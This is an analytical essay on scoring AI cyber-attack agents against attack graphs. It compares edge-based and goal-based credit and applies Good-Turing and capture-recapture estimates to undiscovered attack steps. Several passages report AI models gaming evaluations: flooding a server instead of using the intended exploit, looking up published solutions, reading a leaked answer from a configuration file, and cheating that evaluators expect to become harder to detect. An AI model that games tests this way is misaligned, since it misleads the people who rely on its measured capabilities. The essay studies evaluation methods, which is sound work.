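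ChainGraph marks each finding as confirmed, needing review or rejected, and only confirmed findings count toward a path. In dos Santos's made-up network, one suspected weakness, with an estimated 40% chance of being real, was waiting for review. Leaving it out keeps a doubtful step from inflating the results, but if the weakness is real, the graph lacks an edge. Storing unconfirmed findings separately keeps a record of what to test next, which is lost if an entailment check discards them.

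### What a fixed vocabulary leaves closed

New facts and rules can use only the available predicates. The three-host model has no predicate for software updates, so neither a language model nor an agent that observed an update could represent in the graph that host 2 installs updates from a supplier. The agent could still note the event in its log.

Stevanovic and Wachter's hardest tasks show this limit. One required request smuggling, an attack that exploits a difference in where two servers end one web request and begin the next. The graph did not cover this vulnerability or the other one the task required. Stevanovic and Wachter attribute the failure to rules that were not specific enough. The web predicates they list describe things such as services, login forms, user input and databases, but none describes how two servers interpret the same request. A scanner could still report the weakness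 by name as a known vulnerability, but the rules could not derive it from the servers' behaviour.

ChainGraph lets an agent add any number of hosts, credentials and findings, but its types of connection are fixed. The agent can use them to record that a step requires or produces a credential, but not that it destroys one or stops a service. The graph can therefore grow throughout an attack, but it still relies on the assumption that the attacker never loses access.

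Extending the vocabulary requires new rules as well as new names, and sometimes new data. To model attacks on software built from several AI agents, *ATAG* added predicates for which agents receive a user's input, which tools each agent has and how agents share memory. It also needed rules that use these predicates, and a database of language-model vulnerabilities, because no standard one existed.

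A language model could suggest a new predicate the same way it suggests a rule. In the three-host network, it might add the fact installs_updates_from(2, 3) after finding the supplier's server. The fact would have no effect until a person or another model added the rule for malicious updates.

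## Whether graph-based assessment misses an agent's ability to discover

When an AI agent carries out an attack step that its testers never listed, a score based on their attack graph has no place for it. This suggests that graph-based assessments rate capable agents too low. The argument runs as follows:

1. A graph-based assessment gives credit only for edges in the graph.
2. Capable agents find edges that the graph lacks.
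3. Those edges change what the agents can achieve.
4. The assessment therefore understates the agents' ability.

The conclusion holds for some tests and fails for others, partly because testers differ in what they give credit for.

### Credit for steps and credit for goals

Suppose testers start an agent on host 0 of the three-host network. In their graph, the only route to host 2 is to exploit the web server on host 1 and then log in to host 2 with a password stored on host 1. The agent instead finds an unknown flaw in the login service and uses it on hosts 1 and 2, taking over the target without completing either listed step. The agent scores 0 out of 2 if the testers count completed edges, but gets full marks if they score it on the final goal.

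*AgentCyberRange* uses both methods. In its web applications, a program first checks that the agent's exploit has a required effect, such as reading a secret value from the database. The program gives credit only if the agent also attacked an address on a reference list. *AgentCyberRange* includes this second check because one application can have several flaws of the same type, and the effect alone does not show which one the agent found.

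In the simulated company networks, the agent proves that it controls a host by leaving a file there, and any route to the host counts. The agent can therefore earn credit for using an unlisted edge, but the list of goals is also closed. Of the 156 hosts, 43 belong to the intended attack routes and the other 113 are decoys. All the published single-run success rates are multiples of 1/41, which suggests only 41 goals count. If so, an agent that finds an unplanned way into a decoy earns no credit unless the decoy leads to one of those goals.

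A goal-based score also mixes discovery with everything else an agent has to do. An agent that finds a new flaw but then fails at a routine step gets the same score as if it had found nothing. Another agent may reach the goal using only known steps. *AgentCyberRange* acknowledges that its checks may undercount partial progress and alternative attack paths.

Some tests score an agent only against a list of known vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) measures what share of one organisation's known vulnerabilities an agent finds, using 40 code changes that introduced them. This measure doesn't cover anything else the agent reports. The list came from a bug bounty programme, professional penetration tests and the organisation's own engineers, and each source tends to turn up certain types of flaw. An agent that is good at finding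 other types would score lower than its ability warrants.

### Adding unplanned steps to the list

Testers can also go through an agent's logs, confirm which unplanned steps worked, and add them to the graph. *AgentCyberRange* excludes such discoveries from its main score, which makes scores comparable between agents but leaves some of what they discovered uncounted.

Adding unlisted flaws to the score would cause a different problem. In three runs, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 listed flaws and Claude Opus 4.7 found 29. Suppose GPT-5.5 also found five unlisted flaws and the researchers added them to the list.

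| Agent | Score with 110 listed flaws | Score with 115 listed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31/110 = 28.2% | 36/115 = 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29/110 = 26.4% | 29/115 = 25.2% |

Claude's score falls even though Claude did nothing differently. Extending the list this way favours the agents that testers used to extend it. Agents tested later are also scored against a longer list, so their scores cannot be compared with earlier scores until testers recalculate those.

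Finding the unplanned steps is also slow. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that reading agents' logs by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. It therefore uses a language model to search the logs, and people then check what the model flags. CAISI was looking for cheating, but a reviewer looking for discoveries has the same difficulty, because nobody knows in advance what an unplanned step will look like.

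Even a perfect review covers only the steps an agent took in the recorded runs. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the six systems, yet 14 of the 31 flaws it found appeared in only one of its three runs. If unlisted edges vary as much between runs, a log of one or two runs will miss many that the agent could have found.

### Whether the agent discovered anything

An agent that uses an unlisted edge may only have searched a graph that its builders described badly. For example, some of the unlisted flaws that agents found in *AgentCyberRange* were already public. If the researchers had listed them, finding them would have counted as search.

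Testers can check whether the graph was only missing public knowledge by adding every published vulnerability in the installed software to the fact base, adding rules for documented behaviour, and running the derivation again. If the agent's step now follows, the original graph was missing public knowledge; otherwise, the step is a discovery relative to the richer graph. The check cannot show how the agent arrived at the step, since an agent may work out a published flaw without having read about it.

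The objection changes how we describe what the agent did, but it does not justify the original score. Regardless of who already knew about the attack step, the agent carried it out successfully and got no credit.

A closed list can still measure how well an agent discovers flaws that the testers already know. Testers often know things that the agent does not, so a listed edge can require discovery. Of the 110 flaws in *AgentCyberRange*, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-day vulnerabilities and the researchers had planted the other 36. An agent that finds one of the 54 zero-day or planted flaws has had to discover it, and the scoring program gives it full credit.

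The testers' choice of flaws still limits what they can learn. *AgentCyberRange* leaves out flaws that an outsider could not find through the application, such as those that require knowing private names in the source code. For one planted flaw, the researchers removed a check on file locations from the publishing program WordPress. The agent had to find a familiar type of flaw in an unfamiliar place. Testers cannot plant a type of attack they have not thought of, so a closed list is most likely to understate an agent's ability to discover such attacks.

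### How often an attacker needs an unlisted edge

An unlisted edge extends an agent's reach only if the listed edges do not already lead to the same place. Suppose the graph of the three-host network includes a known flaw in the web server on host 1 and a stored password that works on host 2. An agent that can use both already reaches every host, so discovering a new flaw in the login service does not extend its reach, though it may save time. Once the defender has repaired the web server and changed the password, discovering the login flaw gives the agent both hosts.

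Reports on real break-ins suggest that attackers often need nothing new. The 2026 edition of the yearly data breach analysis by Verizon, a US telecommunications company, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen or misused credentials were the starting point in 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

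Google's Mandiant division investigates break-ins for its clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives the most common ways in for all of its 2025 investigations, and SecurityWeek gives the figures for those that involved cloud platforms:

| First way in | All Mandiant investigations | Cloud investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing (deceiving staff by telephone) | 11% | 23% |
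| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |

The 31% and 32% figures include flaws that were already public, so they are upper limits on the share of break-ins that started with an unknown flaw, which is probably much lower. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to help from AI. Slow patching matters only for flaws that already have a patch. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) likewise attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI.

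These figures suggest that attackers do not usually need zero-day vulnerabilities, but they do not show that attack graphs contain the edges attackers use. For example, calling an employee and persuading them to reset a password is a well-known trick, but a graph built from vulnerability scans has no edge for it.

The figures also cover only how attackers first got in. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, where criminals block access to data and demand payment, the most common starting point (30%) was access from an earlier intrusion. The attackers' later steps may have included unlisted ones.

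Figures from 2025 also cannot show what current agents change. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, with a larger share rated critical or high. More disclosures do not necessarily mean more break-ins, but they give attackers more flaws to choose from wherever patching is slow.

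Attackers also tend to take the easiest way in, so the average break-in reflects the weaknesses of the average victim. If an organisation has repaired everything in its attack graph, an attacker can get in only by routes the graph doesn't list. The ability to discover edges therefore matters most on networks whose graphs show no path, which are also the networks owners are most likely to regard as safe.

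### Edges that exist only in the test

A test can also overstate an agent's ability. Ranges are simplified copies of real networks, and an agent may succeed by exploiting a weakness that exists only because of the simplification.

CAISI found examples in its own version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit a specified vulnerability in a server. The scoring program checks only for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. In one task, the intended exploit was a specially written request that would put the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data, and the program counted this as a success. Across 15 tasks, several models got credit without using the intended vulnerability, and some tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

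The flood of data is a hard case because attackers use such floods against real servers too. It does not deserve credit if the test measures skill at exploiting one vulnerability, but it may if the test measures whether the agent could put a server out of action, provided that a real server would have been just as easy to overwhelm. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post by the test's developers, similarly distinguishes shortcuts from legitimate routes that the scoring did not capture. The developers closed both kinds of gap, and the agents' success rates fell.

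Some unplanned routes have no equivalent outside the test. CAISI found that GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, solved a few CyBench exercises by looking up published solutions. In another case, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI reviews the logs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and knows of no cheating that it missed in its published figures. However, it expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

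Whether a step deserves credit depends on whether it would work in a real network, which neither way of scoring tests directly:

| Step the agent takes | Would it work in a comparable real network? | Edge-based credit | Goal-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Yes | Yes | If it leads to the goal |
| Listed, but the designers made the target unrealistically weak | No | Yes | If it leads to the goal |
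| Unlisted | Yes | No | If it leads to the goal |
| Unlisted, and possible only because of how the test was built | No | No | If it leads to the goal |

Scoring agents on the goals they reach, rather than the graph edges they follow, gives them credit for real discoveries, but also for steps that work only because of how the test was set up. To credit only the real discoveries, an evaluator has to examine each step that isn't in the graph and judge whether a real network would allow it.

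The argument's conclusion is therefore too general. An edge-based score does understate the ability of an agent that uses realistic unlisted edges to reach places it otherwise couldn't. But if the range is also weaker than a real network, the same score may overstate what the agent could do outside it. A goal-based score is less likely to understate discovery but more likely to overstate it. The size of either error depends partly on how many unlisted edges there are, and testers have recorded only those that some agent used.

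### The chance that the next edge is new

Biologists surveying a forest have a similar problem, since a sample of insects never includes every species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating a fuzzer's test inputs as the insects and the different behaviours those inputs trigger as the species. It uses the pattern of rare behaviours seen so far to estimate how much remains unseen.

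The simplest of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate, which needs only two counts. If a sample has n records, and f₁ of them belong to species that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next record is a new species ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose testers have recorded 40 uses of unlisted edges by AI agents, and 10 of these involve an edge seen only once. The chance that the next recorded use involves a new edge is then about 10/40 = 25%. A record picked at random from the 40 has a 10/40 chance of being the only record of its edge, in which case that edge would be new to someone who had seen only the other 39. The chance is about the same for the next record, which is compared with 40 earlier records instead of 39.

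The 25% applies to the next use of an unlisted edge, not to the next run. If one run in five uses an unlisted edge, and no run uses more than one, the chance that the next run produces a new edge is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. The estimate also does not give the number of edges still to find, because the same 25% could come from one common edge that the agents have missed by luck or from hundreds of rare ones.

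The estimate is also unstable when there are few records. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur only once, so the estimate is 3/15 = 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. With two such meanings, the estimate would have been 13%, and with four, 27%. Testers of AI agents will often have samples this small.

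Böhme tested the ecological methods by running a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the samples grew. The methods assume random sampling, but the fuzzer adapts its inputs to what has worked before, so this accuracy was not guaranteed. AI agents also adapt, probably more strongly, since they can read a program's replies and change their plan. The fuzzer results are encouraging, but they do not show how well the estimates would work for agents.

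Testers who find no unlisted edge can still use the method. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if a campaign has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. This is because an error would be a new behaviour, so it cannot be more likely than new behaviour in general. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 recorded actions are of types seen only once. The next action then has about a 3% chance of being of a new type. If using an unlisted edge would count as a new type of action, the chance that the next action reveals one is at most the same.

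A clean record is weak evidence against rare discoveries. If an agent uses an unlisted edge in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the general limit for tests of harmful behaviour. A clean result from a modest test is strong evidence of safety for harms above a certain rate, but for rarer harms, no test of feasible size that only runs a fixed set of tasks is enough. In eight sets of tests Kaur examined, the samples were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

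Testers who check the estimate after every run and stop as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper limit that stays valid however often testers check it. They developed it for failures of AI systems, such as deleting a database, and tried it on records of real coding agents. A tester could apply the same calculation to unlisted attack steps by counting the first use of each new edge as a new failure.

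### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture–recapture estimates how many edges there are in total. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that one search of a network finds 12 unlisted edges and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second search has found 4 of the first search's 12 edges, or one third. If it found one third of all the edges, its own 10 are a third of the total:

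total ≈ 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together the searches have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different edges, so about 12 remain.

The calculation assumes that an edge found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two runs of the same model break this assumption because they tend to find the same edges and miss the same ones. Suppose a network has 60 unlisted edges. The model finds each of 20 with probability 0.5 per run and can never find the other 40. On average, each run finds 10 edges and the two runs have 5 in common, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. This is the number of edges the model can find, but only a third of the number in the network. Böhme's estimates have the same limit, as they cover only what lies within the fuzzer's search space.

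*AgentCyberRange* allows a check against real results, because the number of listed flaws is known. GPT-5.5's three runs found an average of 17.7 flaws each. The published figures imply that 14 flaws turned up in one run, 12 in two and 5 in all three, so any two runs had an average of 9 in common. The estimated total is

17.7 × 17.7 / 9 ≈ 35,

when the list has 110. The estimate is too low even for flaws that GPT-5.5 is able to exploit. When the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable, it exploited 52 in three runs.

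Using different methods for the two searches helps, but flaws that are easy for one method to find are often easy for another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the contest systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and the later fuzzer runs found 34, with 32 in common. Capture–recapture estimates the total as 54 × 34 / 32 ≈ 57. The two searches together had already found 56 different flaws, so the estimate implies that one or two remained, when there were actually seven.

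The estimate can also be too high. If one agent reads source code and another explores the running network, they may find different types of edge and have few in common. With 1 edge in common instead of 4, the estimated total in the first illustration is 120 instead of 30, and with none in common the formula gives no answer.

### Evidence from the rediscovery of zero-day vulnerabilities

Governments have had to consider for years how often independent searches find the same vulnerabilities, because an agency that keeps a zero-day vulnerability secret for its own use leaves everyone exposed if somebody else finds it. RAND, a US research organisation, studied the overlap between privately held vulnerabilities and public discoveries. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that the zero-day vulnerabilities and exploits in the study had an average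 life of 6.9 years, and that others rediscovered about 5.7% per year.

In capture–recapture terms, such a small overlap suggests many undiscovered flaws. Suppose public researchers find 500 flaws in a year, including 5.7% of a private collection. If the collection were a fair sample, the total number of flaws would be about 500 / 0.057 ≈ 8,800. But people who keep flaws secret have reason to choose those that others are unlikely to find, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high.

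Another 2017 study found more overlap. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that a second person found 12.87% of the flaws in Google's Chrome browser within 60 days, and that the rate for the whole dataset reached 19.6% in 2016. At 19.6% overlap, the same 500 flaws would imply a total of about 2,600. The studies addressed different questions, and Herr and Ablon stress that the rate depends heavily on the length of time examined. An estimate for attack edges would depend just as heavily on how long each search lasts and who carries it out.

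AI has since increased the overlap, as the duplicate reports of Linux flaws show. The searchers may be finding the same flaws only because they are alike, but an analyst who put those reports into the formula would get a small total and might conclude that few flaws were left.

The age of recently reported flaws shows how wrong such an estimate can be. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 people reported severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code several times as often as before. People had already searched the same code for years, but an estimate based on how much their searches overlapped would have left out many flaws that those searches could not find and a new kind of searcher later did.

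### Applying the estimates to attack graphs

Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimate of the edges missing from an attack graph. The closest work concerns program behaviour, software flaws and failures of AI systems. The same formulas would apply to attack graphs, but testers would first have to decide when two attack steps count as the same edge.

A flaw in the login service that opens both host 1 and host 2 is two edges but one discovery, and the estimate depends on which is counted. Suppose that 6 of the 10 edges seen only once in the earlier illustration are the same trick used on six different hosts. If they count as one discovery, that discovery has been seen six times, which leaves 4 single sightings in 40 records and lowers the estimate from 25% to 10%. The lower figure is more useful for judging an agent's inventiveness, though a defender who has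 to repair six machines may prefer the higher one.

It would also matter where the records came from. Runs on a cyber range show how likely an agent is to find another new edge on that range, including edges that exist only because the range is weak. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only when the difference is known. To correct for the difference between a range and a company's network, an assessor would need to know how often each type of weakness occurs in the company's network, including types nobody there has recorded.
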